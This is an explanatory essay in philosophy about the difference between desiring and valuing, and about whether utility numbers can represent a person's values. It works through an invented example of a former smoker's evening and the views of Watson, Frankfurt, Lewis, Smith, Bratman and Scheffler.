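# Valuing and Desiring: Can What a Person Values Be Represented by Numbers?

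## What is the difference between valuing and desiring, and what would it mean to put values into numbers?

Desiring and valuing are two attitudes that a person can take towards the same thing. To desire something, as philosophers mostly use the word, is to be in a state that can move one to bring it about. To value something is to hold that it matters or is worthwhile. People want much of what they value, so everyday speech rarely needs to distinguish the two, but a person trying to quit smoking can desire a cigarette without thinking it worthwhile to smoke one. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, assigns numbers to the options she chooses among. Theorists disagree about whether those numbers measure her desires, her values, some mixture of the two, or nothing in her mind at all.

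The literature often does not distinguish valuing from desiring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a standard picture on which an agent's beliefs and her "desires or values" completely determine what she chooses, and it uses both "desirability" and "value" for the quantity that the theory measures. The choice of word makes no difference as long as an agent's desires and her values rank her options the same way.

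### The attitudes and what they are about

Philosophers often use "desire" in a technical sense that covers much more than craving. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* defines it as any motivational state of mind. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, discusses an account of this kind, on which a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce an action, with or without any particular feeling. A desire for tea and a belief that there is tea in the kitchen together lead a person to go to the kitchen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it, as when she wants a mango but doesn't feel like going to the shop. In this wide sense, a person wants to go to the dentist if something in her moves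 her to go, even if she doesn't look forward to it. Rival theories centre on pleasure, on the way a thing appears good, or on the way it keeps drawing one's attention.

Desires also vary in strength, which is usually measured by their power over action. The stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on if all else were equal and she believed she could satisfy either but not both. This measure is imperfect, because a parent's desire for her child's welfare may move her less when she is sleepy than when she is wide awake, though she hardly wants it less. Burdman (2025) argues that desires are stronger or weaker along several dimensions, none of them privileged. If so, a single number for a desire's strength is already a simplification.

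An evaluative judgement is a belief that something is good, worthwhile or better than something else. Philosophers disagree about whether valuing a thing is the same as making such a judgement about it. The essay *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* lists several rival accounts, including that to value a thing is to desire to desire it, that it is to judge the thing good, and that a person can value a thing without judging it valuable. All of these accounts concern a person's attitude. Which things really are good, and how good, is a separate subject that a person can be wrong about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* calls it axiology.

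Philosophers such as John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that judging something to be good can move a person to act without any earlier desire. On the wide definition of desire, such a judgement is itself a desire, so a person's values may partly determine how strongly she wants something. But how strongly something moves her is still a different measurement from how worthwhile she thinks it is.

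A person can want tea by itself, but she prefers tea to something else, such as coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preference as an agent's comparative evaluation. Among the things people compare, *Preference Logic* (Liu and van der Torre, 2025) mentions objects, situations and actions. An action is something the agent does. Its outcome is what results, described in as much detail as she cares about. If she enjoys lemonade only in hot weather, then "lemonade on a hot day" and "lemonade on a cold day" are different outcomes. The situation is the set of circumstances in which she chooses, including the other actions open to her.

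### Mara's evening

Mara has stopped smoking and has a free evening. She has time to do only one of three things, which are smoking with friends, practising the violin and visiting her brother. She strongly wants to smoke. Her desire to practise is weak, and her desire to travel across town to see her brother is slightly weaker. If asked which would be most worthwhile, she ranks visiting her brother first, the violin close behind and smoking far below both. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers mean stronger desire or greater worth in Mara's own eyes.

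| Option | Strength of desire | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke with friends | 9 | 0 |
| Practise the violin | 4 | 6 |
| Visit her brother | 3 | 7 |

By desire the order is smoking, violin, brother. By worth it is brother, violin, smoking, the exact reverse. Mara need not be confused or undecided for this to happen, and she may know perfectly well what each evening would be like. (The philosopher Gary Watson made the gap between what a person wants and what she values the centre of an account of free action.)

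Whether Mara prefers smoking to visiting her brother depends on what "prefer" means. On the theory of revealed preference, which is popular among economists, preferences represent choices or dispositions to choose, so Mara prefers to smoke if she is disposed to light up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. If the judgement is about which evening would be better, Mara prefers to visit her brother, whatever she does.

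### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers and equally ranked options get equal numbers. For a short list of options, such a function exists as long as the ranking covers every pair and is consistent from one pair to the next. Mara's two columns are utility functions that represent different rankings.

The word "utility" can mislead because economists once used it for a quantity of pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure that quantity and argued that social scientists should only make comparisons. Economists then treated the ranking as basic and used numbers to show each option's place in it. So the 7 beside Mara's brother doesn't mean that she will enjoy the visit.

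On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers has meaning, so the worths 0, 6 and 20 would represent the same ranking as well as 0, 6 and 7 do. Suppose Mara wonders whether tossing a coin, heads for her brother and tails for the cigarettes, is better than an evening with the violin. The average of 0 and 7 is 3.5, which is below the violin's 6, but the average of 0 and 20 is 10, which is above it. Since both sets of numbers represent her ranking equally well, she can't use an ordinal scale to decide whether the toss is better.

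A cardinal scale gives meaning to the relative sizes of the gaps as well. If Mara's worths are cardinal, the gap between smoking and the violin is six times the gap between the violin and her brother. Doubling every number and adding ten turns 0, 6 and 7 into 10, 22 and 24, and the first gap (12) is still six times the second (2). Multiplying every number by the same positive number and then adding the same constant to each leaves a cardinal scale as informative as before.

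Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed getting the sizes of the gaps from lotteries. Suppose a ticket gives Mara some chance of the visit to her brother and otherwise the evening of smoking, and we raise that chance until she judges the ticket exactly as worthwhile as the violin. If that happens at six chances in seven, the violin is six sevenths of the way from the bottom of her scale of worth to the top. The same procedure works for desire, with smoking now the top prize. On the numbers in the table, a ticket with one chance in six of smoking, and otherwise the visit, attracts her as much as the violin does, since 4 is one sixth of the way from 3 to 9. The procedure assumes that she rates a ticket by its expected utility, the sum of the prizes' numbers each multiplied by its chance, and that assumption needs its own defence.

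Even a cardinal scale of this kind has no natural zero. The 0 beside smoking marks the bottom of the column, much as 0 °C marks the freezing point of water, so it doesn't mean that Mara finds an evening with her friends worthless. Nor can numbers be compared across the columns, because nothing so far has given the two columns a common unit. Decision theorists make a similar point about two people, who may have identical utilities for three holidays even though one loves the best of the three and the other only dislikes it less than the rest. Likewise, a 9 for Mara's desire to smoke and a 7 for the value she puts on seeing her brother don't show that the desire outweighs the value.

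### Three questions about the numbers

Someone who says that numbers represent Mara's evaluations may be claiming that the numbers predict what she will choose. The desire column predicts that she will smoke. If strength of desire means power over action, this prediction is close to true by definition, and it is informative only when someone has estimated the numbers from other evenings. Numbers can also predict behavior without representing a state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, even theorists who insist that preferences are states of mind allow that machines, plants and institutions may behave in ways that fit a ranking. Some economists want only prediction. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice and dropping the reference to mental states.

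Numbers that predict what Mara does may not represent what she values. She might smoke on every free evening for a month and still sincerely believe that she would have done better to see her brother. The figures 9, 4 and 3 would then predict her behaviour very well but put her values in reverse order. The figures 0, 6 and 7 could represent her values accurately and yet be useless for prediction. Figures can also rank her values correctly but misstate how much more she values one option than another.

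A further question is whether the numbers describe how Mara arrives at her evaluation. She might score each evening for company, health and skill and add up the scores. Or she might remember how her brother sounded on the telephone and see at once that the visit comes first, without doing anything like arithmetic. Or she might have no settled ranking until somebody asks for one. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued in 1993 that people construct their overall preferences when asked, and that the way the question is put influences them. Robert Nozick thought that a person who decides between reasons is assigning weights to them, since the reasons do not come with weights. The same three numbers could fit the result in all these cases.

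Answering yes to one of these questions does not commit us to answering yes to the others. A mathematical proof alone cannot settle them, because a theorem that represents rankings with numbers applies to any ranking that meets its conditions, whether the ranking is by craving, by worth or by the order in which Mara happened to choose things last month.

### Explaining, judging welfare and acting for someone

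What the numbers must represent depends on how people use them. Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. Numbers that are good enough for predicting choices may be a poor basis for explaining or prescribing them.

Whether a preference explains a choice depends on what preferences are. Suppose Mara smokes, and a friend says that she did it because she preferred to. If her preferences are only the pattern in her choices, the friend has related this evening to earlier ones without naming a cause. If they are states of mind, the remark may be a real explanation, but it doesn't specify whether a craving won out over her judgement or her judgement itself changed. Her behaviour would look the same either way. Her choices also depend on her beliefs. Mara may have joined her friends because she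 thought that they had stopped smoking too, in which case her decision to go reveals neither what she desires nor what she values. Daniel Hausman uses the role of beliefs in choice to argue against reducing preferences to choices.

The difference matters for welfare because it determines what counts as a good evening for Mara. On one view, a person is better off the more of her desires are satisfied. Going by the desire column, the best evening for Mara is then the one with the cigarettes. People who hold this view usually amend it to count only core preferences, or only those a person would have after calm, careful deliberation with full information. Either restriction might well bring the result closer to the worth column. But someone has to choose the restriction, and if that person is not Mara, the choice risks being paternalistic. It is also hard to work out what her fully considered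 preferences would be.

The worth column doesn't measure her welfare either. Mara may put the visit first because her brother is lonely, and come home tired and no better off. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1977 that people's preferences extend to other people, social justice and commitments of many kinds. All of these influence a person's choices, but her welfare concerns only herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences concludes that preference cannot be tied closely to both choice and welfare.

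Suppose Mara asks a friend to arrange the evening for her. If he goes by what she has chosen in the past, he brings cigarettes. If he goes by what she holds worthwhile, he buys her a ticket across town to see her brother. If he goes by his own opinion of what is good for her, he is following neither column. Because her brother may be out, the friend needs to know how much she values each evening, not only the order in which she ranks them. Suppose a wasted trip would be as poor an evening for Mara as one spent smoking. With a 90 per cent chance that her brother is at home, the expected worth of the trip is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, a little more than the violin's 6. At 80 per cent it is 5.6, and the violin is the better plan.

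## How can someone want what she does not value?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that "what she most wants" can mean either the object of her strongest desire or what she most values. So the 9 for smoking in Mara's table need not be a mistake, even if she thinks that visiting her brother is the best way to spend the evening.

Watson needed the two meanings of "want" to solve a problem about freedom. On a familiar view, a person is free to the extent that she can do or get what she wants. But anyone who does something intentionally was evidently able to do it, so on this view every intentional act is free, including a kleptomaniac's thefts. Watson keeps the familiar view but takes "what she wants" to mean what she values. The kleptomaniac is then unfree when he steals, because his strongest desire keeps him from getting what he most values.

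### Where the initial values come from

Watson uses decision theory to explain the difference between Hume's and Plato's pictures of practical reason. An agent assigns each possible outcome of her actions a number, its initial value, according to its place on her scale of preference. She then uses these values and the outcomes' probabilities to calculate each action's expected desirability (also called expected utility). If she is rational, she performs the action with the highest expected desirability.

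On the Humean picture, reason does only the second part of this work, which is to compute probabilities and expected desirabilities from whatever initial values a person has. Suppose Mara's friends may be out, so walking to their flat gives her an even chance of a smoke or a wasted walk, which she rates 0 on both scales. If she starts from her desire column, the walk comes to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which is more than the violin's 4, so she should set off. If she starts from her worth column, the walk comes to 0, far below the 7 for visiting her brother, so she should visit him instead. Both calculations are correct. A Humean adviser could use reason to check the arithmetic and to find out whether the friends are at home, but not to tell Mara which column to start from.

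On the Platonic picture, the rational part of the soul determines what has value and how much, so it also supplies the initial values. It moves people to act too, since Watson holds that to think a thing good is already to desire it. He takes little else from Plato. He claims that people have independent sources of motivation. Some of their wants come from their judgements about what is good, while others come from hunger, anger, fear and the like, and arise and persist whatever the person judges to be good.

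A follower of Hume could reply that Mara's ranking by worth is itself a set of calm, settled desires. Hume distinguished violent passions from calm ones, which people easily mistake for reason. Both columns would then record desires of a sort. But a Humean who replies this way still accepts that what moves Mara most strongly tonight can differ from what she ranks first, and disputes only where the ranking comes from.

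### No value at all, or too little

According to Watson, a person can desire something she doesn't value at all. He imagines a woman with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson thinks the player wants to injure his opponent but assigns the injury no positive initial value, not even a small one outweighed by a much larger value on not hurting him.

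These urges are brief and rather mysterious, but Watson sees no reason why a lasting desire couldn't be like them. He compares two men who abstain from sex. One is a celibate who has decided that abstinence makes for the most fulfilling life. He took the value of sex into account when he decided this, and he regards giving it up as a loss, though perhaps a negligible one. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He sees no reason at all to act on them, so in his own view he loses nothing by abstaining.

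The difference between the two men is a problem for anyone who wants to represent values by numbers. Both men rank abstinence above sexual activity, so a utility function that represents one man's ranking of the two lives represents the other's equally well. A cardinal scale without a natural zero doesn't help either, because a low number for sexual activity doesn't show whether the man sees any value in it. To record the difference, one would have to list the considerations each man counts and the weight he gives them, as well as his final ranking.

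Watson concedes that desires for things a person doesn't value at all may be rare. Even the man who blames the devil might have to admit that indulgence would be pleasurable, "and surely that is something". Watson isn't certain of this, because the man might be too anxious to enjoy himself, and it isn't obvious that pleasure is good whatever one takes pleasure in. An unsatisfied desire can also cause suffering, which gives a person some reason to satisfy it. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and tranquillisers or cold showers might do that just as well. If Mara wants a cigarette only to stop the craving, a nicotine patch that stopped it would leave her with nothing to regret, but it wouldn't replace smoking with her friends if she thinks there is something good about that.

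More often, a person sees some value in what she desires most, but sees more value in an alternative. Mara's case is probably like this, because she presumably likes her friends' company. Her 0 for smoking doesn't show that she sees no value in it, since 0 is just the number given to the lowest option in her column.

### Why she wants it

Whether a desire expresses a person's values depends on its source, or on the part it plays in the person's whole system of desires and ends, and not on what the desire is for. Watson points out that someone may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant.

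So appetites needn't be worthless. Some activities have value for people only because people have appetites, and most of us would think we had lost something if tasteless capsules kept us fed and we never felt hungry again. Watson also uses the example of tobacco. Someone who has never craved it can't understand why anyone would finish a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed, but a smoker may find it one of the best parts of the evening. Mara may have thought so before she stopped.

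Some solemn feelings also don't express values. A person may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family, or recoil from divorce although she sees no justification for staying married, only because of how her parents brought her up. Watson classes these attitudes with the appetites because they too persist independently of her judgement. They are easy to mistake for values, since people express them in evaluative language ("divorce is wicked"). If Mara's pull towards her brother were of this kind, it would belong in her desire column and would be no evidence for the 7 in her value column. A questionnaire about what she feels she ought to do might mostly measure the effects of her upbringing.

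Watson admits that it isn't easy to define valuing in a way that excludes such cases. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He says it is something of a fiction that most people have such an articulate plan, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

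Anyone filling in Mara's worth column has to ask her in a cool moment, because a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts. With her friends on the telephone, Mara may sincerely say that a few cigarettes are as good a way as any to spend an evening. An hour earlier she would have denied it, and tomorrow she will deny it again and wish she had been on her guard. Hunger is different, because people think it worthwhile to eat when hungry even while they are full.

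In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects to the word "defensible" in Watson's definition. She argues that calling ends defensible doesn't make them so. Suppose her favourite activity is howling at the moon. Watson's definition allows her to make it definitive of the good life, but other people could still reasonably doubt that living that way is rational. In her view, Watson has only moved the demand for justification from desires to values.

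This objection is serious if values are supposed to have rational authority over desires, as Plato thought they did. But a record of what a person values doesn't require values to have that authority. If someone calmly ranks howling at the moon above everything else and is prepared to defend that ranking, then he values howling most, and an accurate record puts it at the top even if he is mistaken about its worth.

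### Two systems in one person

Watson defines a person's valuational system as the considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, yield her all-things-considered judgements about what to do. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. Mara's valuational system includes her brother's loneliness and her wish to play well. Together with her belief that her brother is at home, it yields the judgement that she should visit him. Her motivational system includes both of these considerations, as well as her craving for nicotine and her dislike of crossing town.

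The two systems have to overlap a good deal, because valuing something involves wanting it in the appropriate circumstances. If Mara had never felt any desire to see her brother, that would count against the claim that she values seeing him. Watson would therefore expect her small desire for the visit, which is 3 on her scale. Her behavior on one evening is rather weak evidence of what she values, though several years of it is decent evidence.

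A free agent, for Watson, can translate her values into action. He thinks that only God, as traditionally conceived, would be entirely free, because God's judgement would be the single source of his motivation. Non-human animals (or so we normally think) have appetites and perhaps passions but no valuational system. For God or for a dog, one column of numbers might do. People need two, and they are free only to the degree that the system behind their judgements also governs what they do. (Harry Frankfurt had located this kind of freedom in desires about one's own desires, which Watson dismisses as further desires joining the same contest.)

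To make all-things-considered judgements, a person has to assign values to the states of affairs she might bring about, and Watson takes this to mean ranking them by their worth. But the expected desirabilities in his account of deliberation depend on how far apart the initial values are. A ranking alone doesn't give these distances, and Watson doesn't explain how a person would get them. He also doesn't claim that a free agent can rank everything, and he allows for ultimate conflicts, tensions she can't resolve, and matters on which she doesn't know what to say.

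### Weakness of will

If Mara smokes while judging that she would do better to visit her brother, she shows weakness of will, also called akrasia. Socrates thought that nobody does this, and that people choose the worse course only out of ignorance. A short argument supports him. If Mara judges the visit better than smoking, she wants to visit more than she wants to smoke. If she wants to visit more, and believes that she is free to do either, she won't intentionally smoke instead. So if she intentionally smokes while believing that she is free to do either, she can't have judged the visit better.

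The argument uses "wants more" twice, and Watson's distinction shows that the phrase can mean two things. The first premise is plausible if wanting the visit more means ranking it higher, since a person who judges something better ranks it higher. The second premise is plausible if wanting more means having the stronger desire. But Mara can rank the visit higher without desiring it more strongly, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

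That explains how weakness of will is possible, but Watson says in a footnote that it doesn't distinguish weakness from compulsion. An addict who couldn't have resisted however hard he tried and a person who gave in a little too easily may both desire the cigarette at 9 and value it at 0. Two years later, in "Skepticism about Weakness of Will", Watson proposed that a weak person gives in to a desire she could have resisted with a normal degree of self-control, whereas a compulsive person could not have resisted even with that much. Mara's two columns contain no information about what she was able to resist, so they can't show whether she smoked freely.

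### Does every desire present its object as good?

Many philosophers have denied that anyone can want something she sees no good in. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this the "guise of the good" thesis. They contrast the motivational conception of desire, which most philosophers since Hume have assumed, with an evaluative conception that goes back at least to Aristotle. On the evaluative conception, to desire something is to see it in a positive light. An example from G. E. M. Anscombe makes this view attractive. If a man says that he wants a saucer of mud, that he doesn't want it for anything, and that there is nothing good about it, we don't understand him.

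If the thesis is true, then Watson's squash player must see some good in smashing his opponent's face. How far this undermines Watson's view depends on what "seeing some good" means. It might be like seeing two lines as unequal even after measuring them and finding that they are the same length. A cigarette could look good to Mara in this way without her believing that it is good. She would then desire it under the guise of the good without valuing it, and all of Watson's examples could still be cases of wanting something without valuing it.

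Or the thesis might mean that Mara has to believe there is some good in the cigarette. Watson would then have to give up his examples of the squash player and the mother, because nobody could desire what she didn't value at all. But Mara could still value the cigarette at 1 and the visit at 7 while wanting the cigarette much more. To merge her two columns, one would have to claim that people desire things exactly in proportion to the good they believe is in them. That is a far stronger claim, and every apparent case of weakness of will counts against it.

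Some philosophers reject even the modest versions. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman complains that much philosophy of action portrays the agent as "a square" who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. Velleman thinks that to desire something is to regard it as something to be brought about, which one can do without regarding it as good. A small child wants things before it has any concept of their being worth wanting, and a person in despair may be drawn to something because it is bad. A defender of the thesis could reply that the despairing person must see some good in defying the world, or in the relief. The defender may be right, but if any attraction counts as seeing some good, the thesis no longer conflicts with anything in Watson.

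In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker argued that people can want what is bad, as when they want to harm someone, and can stop wanting what they still believe to be good. A politician who once longed to improve other people's lives may grow tired or disillusioned and no longer care to, though he still thinks it would be good. This second point counts against Watson's 1975 claim that to think a thing good is also to desire it. If Stocker is right, Mara could honestly rank the visit first and have no desire for it.

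Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and silence doesn't bother him. Quinn argued that a disposition like this gives the man no reason to turn on radios. In the wide sense of "desire", he desires to turn them on, though he sees no good in it.

Some philosophers reply that the radio man has no desire, because a desire disposes a person to feel attracted to its object and he feels no attraction. The disagreement is partly about what "desire" means. Jennifer Hawkins, in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, distinguishes a wide sense of the word, in which every favourable attitude is a desire, from a sense closer to everyday speech, in which desires only sometimes lead to action. The guise of the good is much more plausible for desires in the everyday sense. But someone who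 wanted to predict what the radio man will do would have to give his disposition a high number, whether or not it counted as a desire. That number would not measure how much he values anything, or even how good anything looks to him.

### Watson's second thoughts

In *Free Action and Free Will*, Watson (1987) criticized his own earlier account as too rationalistic. He wrote that it "conflates valuing with judging good", and that "judging good has no invariable connection with motivation" (quoted in Kubala 2017, *Valuing and Believing Valuable*). Kubala adds an example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which a person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without the emotional investment that valuing them would require. There are far more good things in the world than anyone has the time or emotional capacity to value.

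Watson also conceded that a person can wholeheartedly do something she doesn't judge best. She may find it fun or thrilling, love doing it, and have no qualms. A woman who never stopped smoking and never wished to might spend the evening smoking with friends, cheerfully agree that it would have been better to visit her brother, and not mind. On the 1975 account, her motivational system has overridden her valuational system, and she has failed to get what she most wanted. That is hard to believe, because she isn't struggling against anything. Yet her two columns could match those of Mara, who stopped smoking and would be dismayed to find herself with a lit cigarette.

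Kubala thinks people can value things in which they find no value at all. He describes someone who follows a trashy television show, would be upset if the network cancelled it, and feels that it would be right to be upset, but can't name anything valuable about the show. Watson concedes less, since the person he describes may well think that her thrilling evening has some value, just not the most.

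Part of the 1975 account still holds. The squash player wants to hurt his opponent but neither judges it good to do so nor embraces the idea in any other way, so some desires still express nothing a person values. It also still matters why a person wants something. But Watson can no longer assume that a person's considered ranking by worth shows what she values, or that she acts freely only when she acts on that ranking.

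In his later work he separated three sources of motivation, according to Metapsychology's *Agency and Answerability*, a review of his collected essays. Some motives come from what a person cares about, some come from what she endorses as a project, principle or end, and some have a force that depends on neither. Mara might endorse visiting her brother above everything else she could do tonight, care most about the violin, and crave a cigarette. Her table has no column for what she cares about. If caring is part of valuing, the 6 and the 7 may be the wrong way round.

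## What kind of attitude is valuing?

Mara's worth column records which evenings she calmly judges to be better. Watson came to think that a person can judge something good without valuing it. If he is right, the column may not record what she values. Different philosophers have taken valuing to be a desire about one's own desires, a belief, a policy, a mixture of belief and feeling, or a sentiment. Anyone who wants to put Mara's values into numbers has to know which of these to measure.

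### Wanting to want

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This definition is of little use until we know what valuing is, and Lewis wanted to explain valuing without adding anything to the psychology we already accept. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, quote his answer: "valuing is just desiring to desire".

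His example is a thoughtful addict who wants his high but hates wanting it. The addict has no desire for an ordinary sober state of mind, but he wishes he did. Since he wants to want sobriety and wants not to want the high, he values only sobriety. Similarly, Mara would gladly take a pill that ended her craving and made her long for her brother's company, so on this account she values the visit and not the cigarettes. A person can even value something she has no desire for. Stocker's disillusioned politician no longer cares to improve people's lives, but he still values doing so if he wishes he cared.

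The idea of a hierarchy of desires comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Sayre-McCord and Smith explain in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that Frankfurt thought a desire is truly a person's own only if she wants to have it and wants it to lead her to act. He meant this as an account of freedom, and he later denied that it could explain valuing.

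The condition about action also matters for valuing. Frankfurt described a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, though he has no wish to take the drug. The doctor desires to desire the drug, but he doesn't value taking it. A defender of the desire-to-desire account can exclude this case by requiring either that the person want the desire to move him to act, or that he want to have it for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

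Watson's objection is harder to answer. Mara wants to smoke and also wants to be rid of that want. Her second-order desire is only another desire in the conflict, so it doesn't show where she really stands. Going up a level doesn't help. Perhaps Mara also wishes she were less strict with herself about cigarettes. If that third-order wish can override the second-order one, a fourth-order wish could override the third, and so on without end. If we stop at the second order, we need a reason for stopping there.

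Frankfurt replied that a higher-order desire counts only if the person is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no still higher desire to be rid of it. This ends the regress, since Mara only has to lack an objection and doesn't need an endless series of endorsements. But Sayre-McCord and Smith report that many philosophers think this isn't enough. A higher-order desire may go unopposed and still be arbitrary, or have nothing to do with the person's values. A teacher might have given Mara the wish to be more ambitious about the violin, and she might never have thought about it since.

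One could also reply that the desire-to-desire account explains only what valuing is, not why a person's values should prevail over her other desires. The regress is a problem only for someone trying to explain why they should prevail. This seems right, but it leaves open whether valuing is a desire about one's desires.

Gilbert Harman thought that having attitudes towards one's own attitudes is not enough for valuing. In "Desired Desires" he relied on the idea that an intention is partly about itself, so that someone who intends to smoke at eight intends that this intention will lead her to smoke at eight. If so, everyone who plans anything has attitudes towards her own attitudes, including a smoker who has never asked herself what matters. Harman still thought that "valuing is a particular kind of desiring", but Jahn and Beck note that he said he couldn't specify the kind any further.

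### Believing it worthwhile

Michael Smith proposes that "valuing is believing valuable". He adds that to believe something valuable is to believe that we have a normative reason, which is a reason that counts in favour of acting and not just something that happens to move us. Such a belief is a view about which desire we should act on, not another desire in Watson's contest.

People argue about what is worthwhile, and this is easier to understand if their values are beliefs. Smith compares devotion to justice with love of a city in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, his symposium with Lewis and Johnston, where the desire-to-desire account first appeared. The people of Leningrad defended their city through a siege. If someone had asked why they loved Leningrad and not Berlin, they could have said only that they grew up there, and they wouldn't have thought that a Berliner who loved Berlin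 was making a mistake. A person who fights for justice, however, thinks that justice deserves her devotion and that someone who cares nothing for it is mistaken, though she accepts that she might be the one who is wrong.

Smith was writing here about moral judgement, not valuing in general, and the example can be used both against the belief account and for it. The people of Leningrad surely valued their city, although they didn't believe it merited more love than Berlin. A defender of the account can reply that each of them believed she herself had reason to fight for Leningrad, since it was her home. What a person values would then depend on the reasons she thinks she has, rather than on how good she thinks the thing would be for just anyone.

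Smith argues that deliberation would be impossible if beliefs could not move people to act. When people deliberate, they judge that an option would be good in some respect and go on to do it. If Mara could coherently think "visiting him would be good, but so what?", no amount of deliberating would get her to visit. A separate desire to do whatever is good wouldn't help, because that desire would itself have to be connected with her deliberation, presumably through a judgement that it is good to do what is good. We would then have to ask why this judgement moves her when the original one didn't.

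So Smith concludes that evaluative judgement and desire go together unless something interferes. Stocker had listed many things that do interfere, including tiredness, illness, apathy and despair. A person in such a state may see all the good she could achieve but lack the will to pursue it. Smith answers that she is then irrational, in the limited sense that this would not happen to a perfectly rational agent. He points out that the same conditions stop people from drawing inferences they would otherwise draw. On the belief account, Mara still values seeing her brother on a night when she is too exhausted to want anything.

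People judge many more things valuable than they value, which is a problem for the belief account. Svavarsdóttir's reader of the Icelandic sagas is one example. It isn't enough to reply that the reader doesn't think *she* has any reason to study them, because the problem also arises for people who do think they have a reason. Suppose Mara believes she has good reason to learn first aid. She signs up for a course, attends it, and is quietly relieved when the last two classes are cancelled. She has the belief Smith describes, and it even moves her to act, but it would be strange to say that she values first aid. A defender could insist that she values it a little, but it will seem to most people that something is missing, and it looks like a matter of feeling.

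### Deciding what will count

In "Valuing and the Will" (2000), Michael Bratman treats valuing as involving a kind of commitment. Jahn and Beck quote a definition from his later work, on which a person values something, in the relevant sense, when she desires it and has a policy of treating that desire as providing a justifying end in the deliberation that leads her to act. A policy here is a standing intention, such as the intention to keep Sundays free.

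Mara might need a policy even if she never made a mistake about what is good. She believes that music and her family are both worthwhile, but these beliefs may not settle how to spend her free evenings. So she decides that when she makes plans, her brother's company will count for a lot, practising for somewhat less, and the craving for nothing. She needn't think that someone who decided differently would be wrong.

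Bratman answers the regress by appealing to the role such policies play over time. They shape how a person thinks and acts from week to week, and she organises her life around them. A passing wish to be rid of a desire has no such role. So when Mara's policy conflicts with her craving, there is some reason to say that the policy shows where she stands.

Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether a person can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that the desire gives her no reason. Suppose Mara decides to treat her craving as a reason to go out, though she is sure it isn't one. If this is possible, she is only acting as if she had a reason, and it is hard to see why that settles what she values. If it is impossible, then having the policy seems to amount to having the belief, and Bratman hasn't offered an alternative to Smith's view.

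Bratman could agree that nobody values what she believes she has no reason to pursue, and still hold that believing she has a reason isn't enough for valuing. Mara believes she has reasons to do a hundred worthwhile things. She can't plan around all of them, and her beliefs may be too vague to determine how much weight each should get. Her policy settles how much weight each gets in her planning, which her beliefs may leave open.

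It also seems possible to value something without having a policy about it. Kubala's viewer, who would be upset to lose a trashy television show, has probably never decided how much the show should count in his deliberations. Bratman can accept this, because his claim is only about valuing "in the relevant sense", the kind by which people govern themselves. But a person may have other values that are just as much her own, and a list of her policies would leave them out.

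### A mixture of belief and feeling

In his essay "Valuing", Samuel Scheffler says that valuing something involves at least four elements. The person believes that it is good or worthy. She is prone to various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it. She tends to regard those emotions as appropriate. And when she deliberates, she tends to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action.

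All four are present in Mara's attitude to her relationship with her brother. She thinks the relationship is a good one. She worries when he doesn't answer the phone and is delighted when he finds work, and she doesn't consider the worry foolish. She would count the distance from him against a job in another country. Only some of the four are present in her attitude to the first-aid course. She believes she has reason to go and acts on it, but she doesn't mind when the course goes badly.

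This account fits relationships particularly well. Niko Kolodny argued in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that to love a friend is, in part, to value one's friendship with her. Mara may think that her neighbour's friendship with an old schoolmate is as valuable as any of her own. But she doesn't value it the way she values hers, because it isn't hers to keep up, and if it ended she would at most feel sorry for the neighbour.

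Valuing something may differ less from judging it valuable than such examples suggest. Most people who think the sagas valuable would be at least a little sad if the last copies burned. Scheffler himself mentions the possibility that even believing something valuable makes a person emotionally vulnerable to some degree. If so, the reader who only admires the sagas and the scholar who devotes her life to them may differ only in how much they feel and how often the sagas affect their plans.

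Jahn and Beck object that Scheffler never makes clear which of his four elements are necessary for valuing something. He says that valuing "involves" them, which could mean that they are parts of it or only that they usually accompany it. The belief that the thing is valuable may also be redundant, because it may partly consist in believing that one's emotions about the thing are appropriate, which is already on the list. Scheffler allows that those who explain believing something valuable in terms of valuing it can drop this belief and keep the other three elements. They would also avoid the circularity of explaining valuing by a belief about value and that belief by valuing.

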